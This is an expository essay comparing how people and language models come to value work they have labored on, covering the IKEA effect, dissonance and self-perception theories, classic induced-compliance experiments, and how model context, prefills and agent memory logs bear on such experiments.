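# Valuing Work Because One Has Labored on It, in People and Language Models

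## The question and the terms it needs

People often come to like, defend or believe in work because they have done it, even when they didn't choose it. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1950s and explain it with rival theories, including cognitive dissonance, effort justification and self-perception. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Both groups want to know whether labor itself changes how one values a thing, or whether something that usually accompanies labor does.

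Suppose a manager assigns a civil servant a report on flood defenses, a subject on which she has no views. A month later she has rewritten the third chapter four times, she brings the report up at lunch, and she minds a good deal when the ministry talks of shelving it. Now suppose the same report is being written by a language model agent that can open files and run programs. This morning's session has no memory of any earlier one. The agent opens a log of a month's drafts and failed attempts, writes that the report matters, and starts on chapter six. Although the two behave much alike, the civil servant lived through the month and the agent read an account of it. A forged log with the same words would have given the agent exactly the same input.

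### Four outcomes that experiments measure

"She came to care about it" could mean several things, and experimenters measure at least four of them.

One is a shifted opinion. The civil servant now rates flood defenses as more important than she did in January, or than a colleague who never worked on them does. Another is a higher valuation of the product, where she gives the report itself a higher price, grade or rank. Persistence concerns her conduct, including whether she keeps working, for how long, and what she gives up to do so. *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) measured persistence through reservation wages, the lowest pay for which a person will still do the job. The study kept the task and the wage the same across conditions and varied only how meaningful the work seemed. People in the less meaningful conditions required much higher pay to keep working.

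Commitment is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as an attitude that controls a person's conduct, that the person tends to keep without reconsidering, and that shapes further planning. If the civil servant is committed to the report, she books the printer for March and does not ask herself whether to carry on unless something reopens the question.

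Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the others, because in ordinary cases one can occur without the others. Someone who has written a report on flood defenses may now think the defenses vital but the report poor, or be proud of the report but never want to write another. People also persist at jobs they dislike because they need the salary.

Endorsement (judging that something is good or worth doing) and commitment can also occur without each other. A smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to go on smoking has the judgment without the intention. Bratman described the opposite case, in which a person chooses between two options while knowing that neither is better. The person then intends one option without ranking it above the other. So a higher rating after a month's work may show endorsement, but it doesn't show whether there is any commitment.

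Persistence and commitment are the easiest pair to confuse because they look the same until circumstances change. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, wrote specifications for artificial agents and defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. Their definition suggests testing an agent by telling it that another department has already published the same report, or that the manager now wants half of it, and seeing what it drops and what it keeps. The number of steps it took before the change doesn't show whether it was persistent or committed.

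Language models also show a gap between what they report about themselves and what they do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's answers about itself predicted its measured behavior less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (0.35). *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behavior, ten times each with the options shuffled, and found that their answers only partly matched how they had acted on everyday tasks. Because of this gap, and because a model faces no consequences for merely stating a preference, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to perform the tasks they chose. If the agent writes that the flood report matters, that is evidence of its stated opinion. To study persistence, a researcher has to watch what the agent does.

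### The same object, with one thing changed

Suppose the civil servant gives her own report eight out of ten and a colleague's report six. Her report may be better, so a good test keeps the object the same and changes only who made it, how much effort it took, or who the judge believes made it.

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named the tendency to overvalue what one has made and gave two clean examples of it. In one, people folded an origami frog or crane and bid their own money for it. Strangers who did not know who had folded it then bid on it too. The makers bid $0.23 on average and the strangers $0.05. In the other, some people assembled a plain black storage box while others received an identical box already built. The builders bid $0.78 and the others $0.48.

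Even with the object held fixed, four things can pass for an effect of labor.

Selection is the simplest alternative explanation. People who volunteer to write about flood defenses probably liked the subject beforehand, and if so, the liking led to the labor. Random assignment removes this problem at the start of an experiment, but the problem returns if people who dislike the task drop out before the final rating.

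Skill raises the quality of the product. If a month's practice made the report better, a higher rating is accurate. Makers can also fit a thing to their own taste, which gives them a sound reason to pay more for it. The storage box study ruled that out because everyone's box came out the same. In the origami study, the strangers' bids rule out quality as the explanation. Strangers paid an average of $0.27 for pieces folded by experts, so they were willing to pay for quality, but they saw little of it in the amateurs' work.

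Knowledge of the product is harder to control for. The civil servant knows which figures she checked and why chapter four is short. A reader who knew as much might rate the report as highly as she does, or lower, because they would also know its flaws. Norton and colleagues let the non-builders inspect their boxes, which reduces the difference in knowledge but doesn't quite eliminate it. A stricter control would have someone study the object for as long as the maker spent making it.

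People may also value a thing because they feel they own it, however they got it. *Owning what one did not make* describes three routes to that feeling: controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Making something with effort can involve all three at once. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* favors ownership over effort as the explanation, partly because earlier work found that children's valuations did not vary with their effort.

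In a Lego experiment by Norton and colleagues, each member of a pair received a small set and bid on both sets. Across all conditions, participants bid $0.54 for the set assigned to them and $0.33 for their partner's. The gap was statistically reliable only among people who had built their set and left it built, not among those given a finished set. This is evidence against assignment alone explaining the gap, but the finished-set group had only 38 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Ownership also may not be a rival explanation to labor. If working on a thing makes it feel like one's own, and that feeling raises the price, then labor raises the price through ownership. Labor and ownership are competing explanations only where one can occur without the other.

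### What a language model has to go on

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token depends partly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Anything the model can recite without looking it up comes from the weights. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this parametric memory. Developers can later change the weights by fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

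The other term is the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens to working memory. Recent Claude models can hold a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so after several exchanges the input includes the model's own earlier replies as well as what others wrote.

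A conversation consists of user turns, which normally hold what the person wrote, and assistant turns, which normally hold what the model wrote. By default, the model's server keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation each time, with a label on every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that developers may write the earlier assistant turns themselves. An experimenter can therefore put an essay the model never produced in an assistant turn.

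A prefill, in the broad sense, is any text that an experimenter places in the model's own turn so that it appears to be the model's work. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for text in the final assistant turn that the model then continues. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject requests with this narrower kind of prefill, but they still accept invented assistant turns earlier in the conversation. Researchers call output "on-policy" when the tested model produced it.

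This makes the same-object comparison far easier to run on models than on people. A researcher can place the same essay in the assistant's turn in one run and in the user's turn in the next, so that only the apparent author differs. Psychologists can't do quite the same with people, because people remember what they wrote.

The result is hard to interpret because earlier text tends to push later output in its own direction, whoever wrote it. This is called context carry-over. If a model favors flood defenses after "writing" an essay in praise of them, the essay's arguments alone may explain the preference. Only the run with the essay in the user's turn can show whether apparent authorship added anything. Selection is a problem for models too, because a model free to choose its side will probably write the essay it was already inclined to agree with.

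Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop on their own. The model calls a tool, reads the result, and decides on the next call. The record of those steps is the agent's action history. Long jobs outgrow the context window, and developers have two common remedies. In compaction, the model replaces the conversation with a summary, which may lose some details. In note-taking, the agent writes files that a later session reads. Such notes can read like a person's diary. In Anthropic's example, an agent playing a Pokémon game keeps a tally that reads, in part, "for the last 1,234 steps I've been training my Pokémon in Route 1".

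For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends that the first session create a progress log and a feature checklist. Each later session starts by reading both and updates the log before it ends. The records are needed because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic put it in a sentence VentureBeat quoted.

A model with no other memory can learn of past labor only through text in its context or through training that altered its weights. The month of work on the flood report reaches this morning's session as a file. That file also records which sources proved useless and what remains to be done, and an agent might sensibly carry on for those reasons alone. The agent may also be acting on an instruction, because when developers enable Anthropic's memory tool, the model is automatically instructed to look for earlier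 progress before doing anything else. An agent that then resumes chapter six has followed that instruction. A researcher would need to remove the instruction, or pair it with a log of a different project, before attributing the agent's choice to the month of work.

The contents of the record also vary by model. By default, recent Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns in the context, while many older ones had it removed. A model that can reread why it made a choice has less need to infer an attitude from its behavior than one that sees only the choice.

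### Cohen's d

Experiments in this field use different scales, such as dollars, seven-point ratings, and minutes worked. To compare their results, researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around their group's average.

The storage boxes make a convenient example. Builders bid $0.78 with a standard deviation of $0.63, and non-builders bid $0.48 with a standard deviation of $0.40. The difference is $0.30. If the groups were of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared deviations:

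√((0.63² + 0.40²) / 2) ≈ 0.53

d = 0.30 / 0.53 ≈ 0.57

Participants who built the box bid, on average, a little over half a standard deviation more than those who didn't. If bids followed a bell curve, a randomly picked builder would outbid a randomly picked non-builder about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 if building had no effect. The same participants also rated how much they liked the box. Builders averaged 3.81 and non-builders 2.50, which gives a d of about 0.99. The effects on liking and price were quite different within the same experiment, which is a good reason to check what a study measured before quoting its effect size.

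By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature. He also warns that several calculations are called d. When the same people give ratings before and after, some researchers divide the average change by the spread of the individual changes, and the result may not be comparable with a d from two separate groups.

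The denominator of d, the standard deviation, causes trouble for language models because repeated runs of one model may hardly differ, whereas people differ from one another. Suppose a task moves the average rating from 6.0 to 6.5. With a standard deviation of 1.0, which is fairly typical for people, d is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift gives a d of 5. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) discusses the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer every time, so the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. It traces part of the problem to sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A researcher can therefore change d by changing the temperature.

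This may be part of why models often look more suggestible than people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than the human ones, and some appeared where the original studies had found none. When a model's d is several times the human figure, it is usually safer to compare the raw shifts in points on the scale.

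## Why doing a task might change how one sees it: the rival theories

The civil servant had no views on flood defenses in January, but by February she cared what happened to her report. Psychologists have at least five explanations for a change like hers. She may be getting rid of an unpleasant feeling, protecting her opinion of herself, drawing a conclusion from her own conduct, enjoying the proof of her skill, or becoming aware of information that was already implicit in her actions. These explanations often predict the same behavior, which is largely why the dispute has lasted since the 1960s.

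### Discomfort from conflicting beliefs

The oldest of the five theories comes from the social psychologist Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). It starts from "cognitions", the things a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behavior. Many pairs of cognitions are unrelated, such as how long boat mail takes to reach Paris and whether a dry July suits the corn in Iowa. Two related cognitions are dissonant if, considering only those two, one implies the opposite of the other. For example, a person who knows that only friends are nearby and still feels afraid has a dissonant pair.

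Dissonance is uncomfortable, and on this theory the discomfort pushes people to reduce the dissonance, much as hunger pushes them to eat. A smoker who learns that smoking is harmful can stop smoking, which changes one of the two cognitions, or look for articles that criticize the research, which adds cognitions that favor smoking. People change whichever cognition is least resistant to change. They can't undo a past act, so they often change their opinion instead.

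Festinger also described how much dissonance there should be. It depends on the share of relevant cognitions that conflict with the act, with each one weighted by its importance:

dissonance = importance of the conflicting cognitions / importance of all the relevant cognitions

Suppose someone is paid to tell a stranger that a dull job was fun. In this invented example, knowing the job was dull has an importance of 3, and a tiny payment has an importance of 1. The dissonance is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If a larger payment has an importance of 9, the dissonance falls to 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. Festinger's own example was a man offered a million dollars to announce that he likes comic books, who would take the money and feel almost no conflict. Surprisingly, the theory predicts that among people who agree to make such a statement, those with the smallest reward should change their minds the most. Festinger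 and Carlsmith tested this in 1959 by paying people $1 or $20 to praise a peg-turning task.

Hard work can also create the conflict. Knowing that one spent a month on a report is dissonant with thinking the report worthless, and thinking better of the report removes the dissonance. Psychologists call this effort justification. The civil servant is not an especially good candidate for it, because her manager's order and her salary both give her reasons for having done the work, which lowers the dissonance. An unpaid volunteer who chose the same month of drudgery should have a larger change of opinion.

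### A threat to one's self-image

Dissonance theory's test, whether "one implies the opposite of the other," is loose. Greenwald (1975) recalled in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that in the early 1960s, the best way for researchers to find out whether a planned procedure would produce dissonance was to ask one of the theory's leading advocates.

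Elliot Aronson, another social psychologist, proposed a rule of thumb in 1968 for finding dissonance, which was to look for violations of people's firm expectations. Some of people's firmest expectations are about themselves. Thibodeau and Aronson (1992), in *Taking a Closer Look*, restated the view that dissonance arises when a person violates an important part of their self-concept.

In Aronson's version, the person who praised the dull job believes she is honest and sensible, but notices that she misled a stranger for very little pay. These thoughts clash and make her uncomfortable. She can end the discomfort by deciding that the job was somewhat interesting, so she hardly lied. Similarly, someone who has labored on a task for a month can think that a competent person would not spend that long on something pointless.

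This narrows Festinger's theory in a way that experiments could detect. A person who regards himself as a habitual liar expects himself to lie, so he should feel little pressure to revise his view of the job, even though "it was dull" and "I called it fun" conflict as much for him as for anyone.

### Inferring an attitude from behavior

Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that the same results can be explained without discomfort. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) quotes in full his 1972 statement of self-perception theory. The theory holds that people come to know their own attitudes partly by inferring them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, and that when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an outside observer.

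If someone asks the civil servant whether she cares about flood defenses, she may remember bringing them up unprompted at lunch and conclude that she does. A colleague at the table would conclude the same. Both would be less sure if the manager had been there, since people have other reasons to talk about their work in front of a manager.

Bem put this in words only. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives one way of writing it down, as an illustration:

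P(like | act, situation) = P(act | like, situation) × P(like) / P(act | situation)

The left side is the probability that one likes the task, given what one did and the circumstances. P(like) is the probability that one likes it before considering the act. The denominator is the overall probability of the act, counting both people who like the task and people who don't.

Take someone with no idea whether she liked a task, so that P(like) is 0.5. She praised it for a small payment. Suppose people who like the task would do that with probability 0.9, and people who don't with probability 0.3. Then

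P(like) after the act = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

With a large payment nearly everyone would praise the task, so the two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.85:

P(like) after the act = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Her opinion changes a good deal when the pay is small and hardly at all when it is large. Festinger also predicted this, but the calculation does not involve discomfort.

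The rule also shows why the inner cues have to be weak. If she is already fairly sure that she dislikes the task, with P(like) at 0.05, the small-pay evidence raises it only to about 0.14. The rule also shows how she could misjudge her own attitude. Suppose she starts at 0.5, but the experimenter pressures her so subtly that she does not notice, and the true chance of praise from someone who dislikes the task is 0.7 instead of 0.3. Her estimate should rise to about 0.56, but it rises to 0.75 because she underestimates the pressure.

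Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that Bem's account misses two findings. First, self-reports and physiological measures both indicate that dissonance feels bad. Second, people who have picked one of two similar objects later rate it higher and also choose it more often. Cushman takes these later choices as evidence that their desires really changed. The first finding is more damaging to Bem, because someone who has merely concluded that she likes the object also has a reason to pick it again. Her later choices therefore can't show whether she has a new desire or a new belief about an old one.

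### Competence and completion

None of these theories is specifically about making things. Norton, Mochon and Ariely proposed that the IKEA effect comes from feelings of competence. A person who finishes building a box has proof that they can do such things. They associate the good feeling with the box and value it more as a result.

The competence account requires a finished product, but not conflict, a previous opinion about boxes or a free choice about whether to build one. If the builder gives up halfway or takes the box apart, the proof of competence is gone, and the extra value should disappear too. Effort justification doesn't predict this, because the builder has spent the hour either way, and an hour that leaves only a pile of panels arguably needs more justifying. In the Lego experiment, people reliably bid more for their own set than for their partner's only if they had built it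 and left it built. This fits the competence account better, although ownership might also explain it, because people who took their set apart had less of a finished object to feel they owned.

The account explains little about tasks that leave no product to be proud of. It suggests that the civil servant's attachment should depend more on whether chapter three turned out well than on her having rewritten it four times.

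### Rationalization as a source of information

Dissonance and self-perception are accounts of how people come to justify what they have done. Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, asked why people would have evolved this habit, which he calls rationalization. A person who rationalizes constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and then adopts them. This seems to add a second mistake to the first. If a person wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and wanders into the living room, deciding that the cookies must be in the living room does not help.

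Cushman argues that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of people's behavior without reasoning, and that natural selection, past rewards and cultural transmission have made these guides fairly good. Pregnant women in Fiji, for example, avoid certain seafood because it is taboo. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but the women don't know this precisely. A woman who rationalizes her own avoidance concludes that the fish is dangerous, and can then infer that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to sick relatives. Cushman calls her belief a useful fiction because it is true, or nearly true, of the fish, even though she actually avoided it to follow a norm.

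Cushman proposes that rationalization approximates Bayesian inference, so a candidate belief has to fit both the act and what the person already knows. This would keep people from inventing useless fictions. Someone who recoils from a snake by instinct could explain it by supposing that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows. Either belief would make the recoil sensible, but the person would reject the second because they already know that animals can't use crossbows.

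The arithmetic is close to the illustration of Bem's theory, but the result means something different. For Bem, the 0.75 is the person's confidence that she already liked the task. On Cushman's view, she may not have liked it before, and she comes to like it by reasoning as if she had.

How much one can learn from rationalizing an act depends on where the act came from. A habit carries information about what has worked before, but writing a report that a manager assigned shows little more than that someone thought it worth paying for. Cushman cites an experiment that tricked people into believing they had subliminally chosen between two vacation destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. They came to like the one they had supposedly chosen, even though they had made no choice to learn from. He accepts such cases and claims only that rationalization is useful on average. That claim is hard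 to check, and even if it is true on average over human evolution, it might not apply to offices or laboratories, where other people decide what one does.

Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall (2020), in *Letting rationalizations out of the box*, welcomed Cushman's attempt but doubted that beliefs and desires are as neatly separated in the mind as his model requires. They also thought he had neglected social interaction. That criticism seems fair for assigned work, since people do much of their justifying aloud, to colleagues. Cushman accepts persuading others as a separate and partial explanation for rationalization.

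### Where the predictions come apart

The theories differ in the conditions they require for an attitude to change. Some of these entries are interpretations, because the original statements of the theories do not cover every condition.

| | Dissonance (Festinger) | Self-image (Aronson) | Self-perception (Bem) | Competence | Useful fiction (Cushman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed; a good feeling does the work | Possible, as the means |
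| Free choice | Matters, because force or high pay is a reason for the act | Matters, because the person must feel responsible | Matters as evidence; a forced act reveals little | Not needed | Not needed, but the act must carry information |
| Clear prior attitude | Some belief must conflict with the act | A firm view of oneself is needed | A hindrance | Not needed | Not needed |
| Memory of the act | Needed while the conflict lasts, not afterwards | Same as dissonance | Needed when the inference is made | One must know that one made the thing | Needed when the belief is formed, not afterwards |
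| Completion of the task | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

Completion separates the theories most clearly. The row on prior attitudes appears to separate them just as clearly, and two research teams tested it in the early 1970s. They had students who favored student control of the curriculum write essays against it, and prompted some of them to think about their original opinion. The teams reasoned that this reminder would produce more attitude change if dissonance was at work, because it would sharpen the conflict, and less if self-perception was at work, because it would give the students a clear inner cue. One team's results favored self-perception and the other's favored dissonance.

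Greenwald then showed that each theory could have made the other's prediction. Being reminded of an old opinion can make it harder to give up, so a dissonance theorist may expect less change. A self-perception theorist may expect more, because an act that goes against a person's known views is more informative. His example was a priest, long known as an opponent of abortion legislation, who carries a sign supporting the legislation at a demonstration.

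Bayes' rule gives the same result. With a prior of 0.05 and the earlier small-pay figures, the act raised the probability of liking only to 0.14. But if a real opponent would carry such a sign with probability 0.01 instead of 0.3, the act raises it to about 0.83. A clear prior attitude affects both the prior probability of liking and how strongly the act counts as evidence of it, and Bem's theory does not specify which effect is larger. Bem and a coauthor had written in 1970 that the choice between the theories was a matter of "loyalty or aesthetics".

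Greenwald limited his argument to effects on what people think. He allowed that bodily effects might be different, because arousal is part of dissonance theory but not of self-perception theory.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, used arousal in this way and proposed that each theory is right about a different kind of behavior. On any issue, a person finds a range of positions acceptable and rejects others. If they argue for an acceptable position a little beyond their own, nothing conflicts, and they may infer that they hold it. Arguing for a position they reject causes discomfort, which leads them to change their attitude.

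To test this, they gave people a chance to blame any discomfort on something external. If discomfort drives the change, people who blame it on something else have no reason to revise their opinion. Given that chance, people who had committed themselves to a position they rejected did not change their attitudes relative to people who had little choice about the position, but people who had committed themselves to an acceptable position still changed theirs.

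This is better evidence than another comparison of ratings would have been, because the two theories differ on whether the supposed source of the discomfort should matter. It doesn't cover positions that a person neither accepts nor rejects, which is where people often start when they are assigned work on an unfamiliar subject. The civil servant had no range of acceptable views on flood defenses. Self-perception seems the more likely mechanism for her, but only because her inner cues were weak.

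### Running three of the theories as programs

Another way to find out what a theory entails is to write it as a procedure. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this for the theories of Festinger, Aronson and Bem in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026). They used Gemma 2, a language model Google released in 2024, to play simulated people in three classic experiments, while a separate game master, as in a tabletop game, described what happened around them.

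Each theory became a series of questions that the model answered before the character acted. In the Festinger procedure, the model summarized the character's situation, listed three attitudes and three beliefs, and judged whether any of them conflicted. If so, the program added a sentence stating that the conflict was causing the character psychological discomfort. The model then proposed three ways to resolve the conflict, picked one, and stored it as a new thought in the character's memory. The Aronson procedure was similar but looked only for conflicts with the character's view of themselves as moral and competent. In the Bem procedure, the model answered three questions: what kind of person the character's actions suggested they were, what kind of situation they were in, and what such a person would do in it. A plain version had no such questions.

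In the first experiment, characters rated household products, chose one of two to take home, and rated them again. In the second, they did the peg-turning task and agreed to praise it to the next participant for $5 or $200, while a comparison group agreed only to talk about it. In the third, some characters waited ten minutes expecting to eat a dead earthworm and then learned they could measure it instead. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each condition.

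| Result | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rating of the chosen product, hard choice | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of the chosen product, easy choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment of the pegs (−5 to 5), $5 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of the pegs, $200 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Enjoyment of the pegs, comparison group | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
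| Ate the worm after expecting to | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm when free to choose from the start | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

All three theories reproduced the classic patterns: liking rose more after a hard choice, people enjoyed the task more when they were paid less, and most people ate the worm once they had expected to (80% did in the original study).

Matyas and colleagues report making many adjustments by hand before all three procedures produced the known effects. At first the characters treated the pegs as a meditation exercise, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding the task tedious. The characters helped the experimenter because he seemed stressed, whatever the pay, so the researchers specified that $5 was very little and $200 very generous. Characters often picked the product that was meant to be undesirable, voicing distrust of consumer technology or criticism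 of capitalism, and some raised research ethics over the worm.

The exercise shows that the theories are underdetermined in two ways. First, they leave many steps unspecified. Bem never said how the inference runs, so the team borrowed its three questions from work in political science. Second, the results do not settle which theory is right, because three different procedures produced much the same pattern of ratings. A fourth might have done as well with enough tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet systematically tested the effects of rewording the prompts or removing steps.

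The procedures did differ in one further test, in which characters first wrote about a value that mattered to them. In people, this usually makes later attitude change much smaller. The Aronson characters showed this reduction whatever value they wrote about, while the Festinger and Bem characters showed it only if the value helped to justify the task. But the Aronson procedure explicitly checked whether a character had recently affirmed a value, so the difference mostly confirms that the program ran as written.

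For the same reason, none of this tests whether language models have dissonance. In the Festinger prompt, the researchers instructed the model not to count a conflict as dissonance if a significant reward had compelled the act, so the theory's prediction about large payments was written into the prompt. They also told the model that people tend to rationalize what they have done. Gemma 2 was writing sentences for a character the program had described as uncomfortable, and the researchers say they were not studying the model itself.

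The plain version comes closest to a test of the model itself. Matyas and colleagues report that the model showed no attitude change in any condition, which is about right for the products and the worm. But its peg ratings were 1.15 and 1.33 in the two paid groups and 0.40 in the comparison group, a gap of at least four standard errors. The smaller payment did not produce the higher rating that the theories predict. The paid characters had also agreed to call the task "enjoyable and interesting", and the model read those words before giving its rating, so context carry-over could account for the whole difference.

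## Experiments in which people argue for a view they do not hold

The peg-turning study that Matyas and colleagues simulated is an early example of induced compliance, a design in which an experimenter leads people to argue for something they don't believe and then measures what they believe. This design became the main way to test the theories of Festinger and Bem. It also resembles a common situation at work, where someone has to make a case that somebody else came up with.

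### One dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave 71 male Stanford students an hour of deliberately tedious work. Each student spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch and made notes so that the tasks would look like the whole study.

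The experimenter then told each student, falsely, that the study compared people who had been told beforehand that the tasks were fun with people who had been told nothing. Pretending to be embarrassed, he told some students that the man who usually praised the tasks had cancelled, and he offered each of them $1 or $20 to fill in. Those who agreed went to a waiting room and told a young woman, who worked for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. When she objected that a friend had found the experiment boring, most students assured her that it was very interesting. The control group did the same hour of work but did not praise it to anyone.

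Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to be running a separate survey and did not know which group a student was in, asked each student to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, 1.35 among those paid $1 and −0.05 among those paid $20, with 20 students in each group. The difference between the two paid groups was statistically significant, and the published test statistic implies an effect size (d) of about 0.7. The $1 group was also the most willing to take part in a similar experiment (1.20, against −0.25 for the $20 group), but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

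The result can't be explained by the $1 students having argued harder and so convinced themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who didn't know how much each student had been paid scored them. The $20 students scored slightly higher on all five measures, including persuasiveness.

The discarded data are a bigger concern. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students, seven from the $1 group, four from the $20 group and none from the control group. Some had been suspicious or refused the job, but two of the $1 students had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it. People like that are probably the least likely to decide that the pegs were fun, so removing a few of them would noticeably raise the average in a $1 group of only 20.

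Everyone in the study had done the same hour of work, so the labor can't explain any difference between the groups. The groups differed in whether they had praised the work and how much they were paid to praise it. The control group's rating suggests that an hour of turning pegs does not by itself make people like it.

### Observers who only heard about it

Bem's 1967 paper included a test of his claim that discomfort was unnecessary. He had 75 undergraduates listen to a recording about a student called Bob Downing, who had done the two tasks. Some heard that Bob then took $1 to praise the tasks, some heard that he took $20, and the rest heard about neither payment nor praise. The undergraduates estimated how much Bob had enjoyed the tasks. The average estimates were 0.52 for the $1 condition, −1.96 for the $20 condition and −1.56 for the control condition. These are all lower than the real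 students' ratings, but the $1 average was again well above the other two.

The observers had told no lie to feel bad about, so the description alone was enough to predict the pattern. The real participants may still have reached their ratings in a different way. An observer can also predict that someone who skipped lunch will want dinner, but the hungry person doesn't infer hunger from the missed meal. Critics also pointed out that each participant knew how the tasks had felt, which the recording left out. On Bem's theory, this omission matters little if the feelings were faint, which is plausible for spools and pegs but less so for a topic on which people have firm views.

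Self-perception theory also predicts that rewarding people for an activity they already like should lead them to infer that they like it less. The reward makes doing the activity poor evidence of liking it, just as a large reward makes praise poor evidence of liking. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, tested this on 51 nursery-school children who enjoyed drawing with felt-tip markers. Some children drew to earn a certificate with a gold seal, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and some received nothing. A week or two later, when the markers were out during free play, the children who had expected the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 18% for the surprised children and 17% for those who got nothing.

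Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. On Bem's account, a child who draws expecting a certificate concludes that she drew to get it. A surprise certificate can't have been her reason for drawing, so it doesn't reduce her interest. The study also measured behavior rather than ratings, which makes it better evidence about persistence than anything in the peg study.

Researchers argued for years about how much rewards reduce interest in general. Cameron and Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do little harm to interest, except when people expect a tangible reward merely for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected tangible rewards reduced later voluntary engagement by a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, while praise increased it. The two sides disagreed more about which studies to include in the average than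 about the children with the certificates, because studies of dull tasks and verbal praise both raise the average. Someone like the civil servant, who had no interest in flood defenses to begin with, has little interest for a salary to reduce.

### From payment to choice

Other experiments soon found the opposite of the peg result, with attitudes changing more when the pay was higher. This would be expected if payment acts as reinforcement, attaching a good feeling to the position a person argues for. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, proposed that both patterns were real and that which one appeared depended on whether people were free to refuse.

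In the first experiment, people who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes more when the payment was small, and people with less freedom changed more when it was large. The second experiment started from a procedure by the psychologist Milton Rosenberg that had favored reinforcement. A close copy of his procedure again produced more change with the larger payment. In a version altered so that people could realistically say no, the smaller payment produced more change. Timing mattered because people who learn about the money only after committing to the task can't have considered it when deciding.

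In *Attitude change and attitude attribution*, Calder, Ross and Insko (1973) had 108 women tell a waiting person that a dull task was interesting. They varied the payment, the freedom to refuse and whether the lie had bad consequences. When it did, low pay produced more attitude change than high pay among women who were free to refuse, and less among women who were not. Neither pattern appeared when the lie had no bad consequences. They also had observers judge the same situations, as Bem had. The observers' judgments mostly matched the participants' attitudes, but they misjudged the women who were free to refuse, the group to which dissonance theory is supposed to apply.

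After this, researchers largely varied choice instead of money. In the usual version, students write a short essay supporting a policy they oppose. The experimenter simply tells some to begin and reminds the others that taking part is voluntary. Nearly all write the essay either way, so the experimenter changes how free they feel more than what they do.

### Pills and skin conductance

Researchers used this procedure to test whether discomfort causes the change in attitude. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, gave 77 male students a pill, supposedly for an unrelated study, and then had them write against their own views, with either high or low choice about doing so. When students expected no side effects, those with more choice changed their attitudes more, as usual. This difference nearly vanished among students who believed the pill would make them tense, and it grew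 among those who believed it would relax them.

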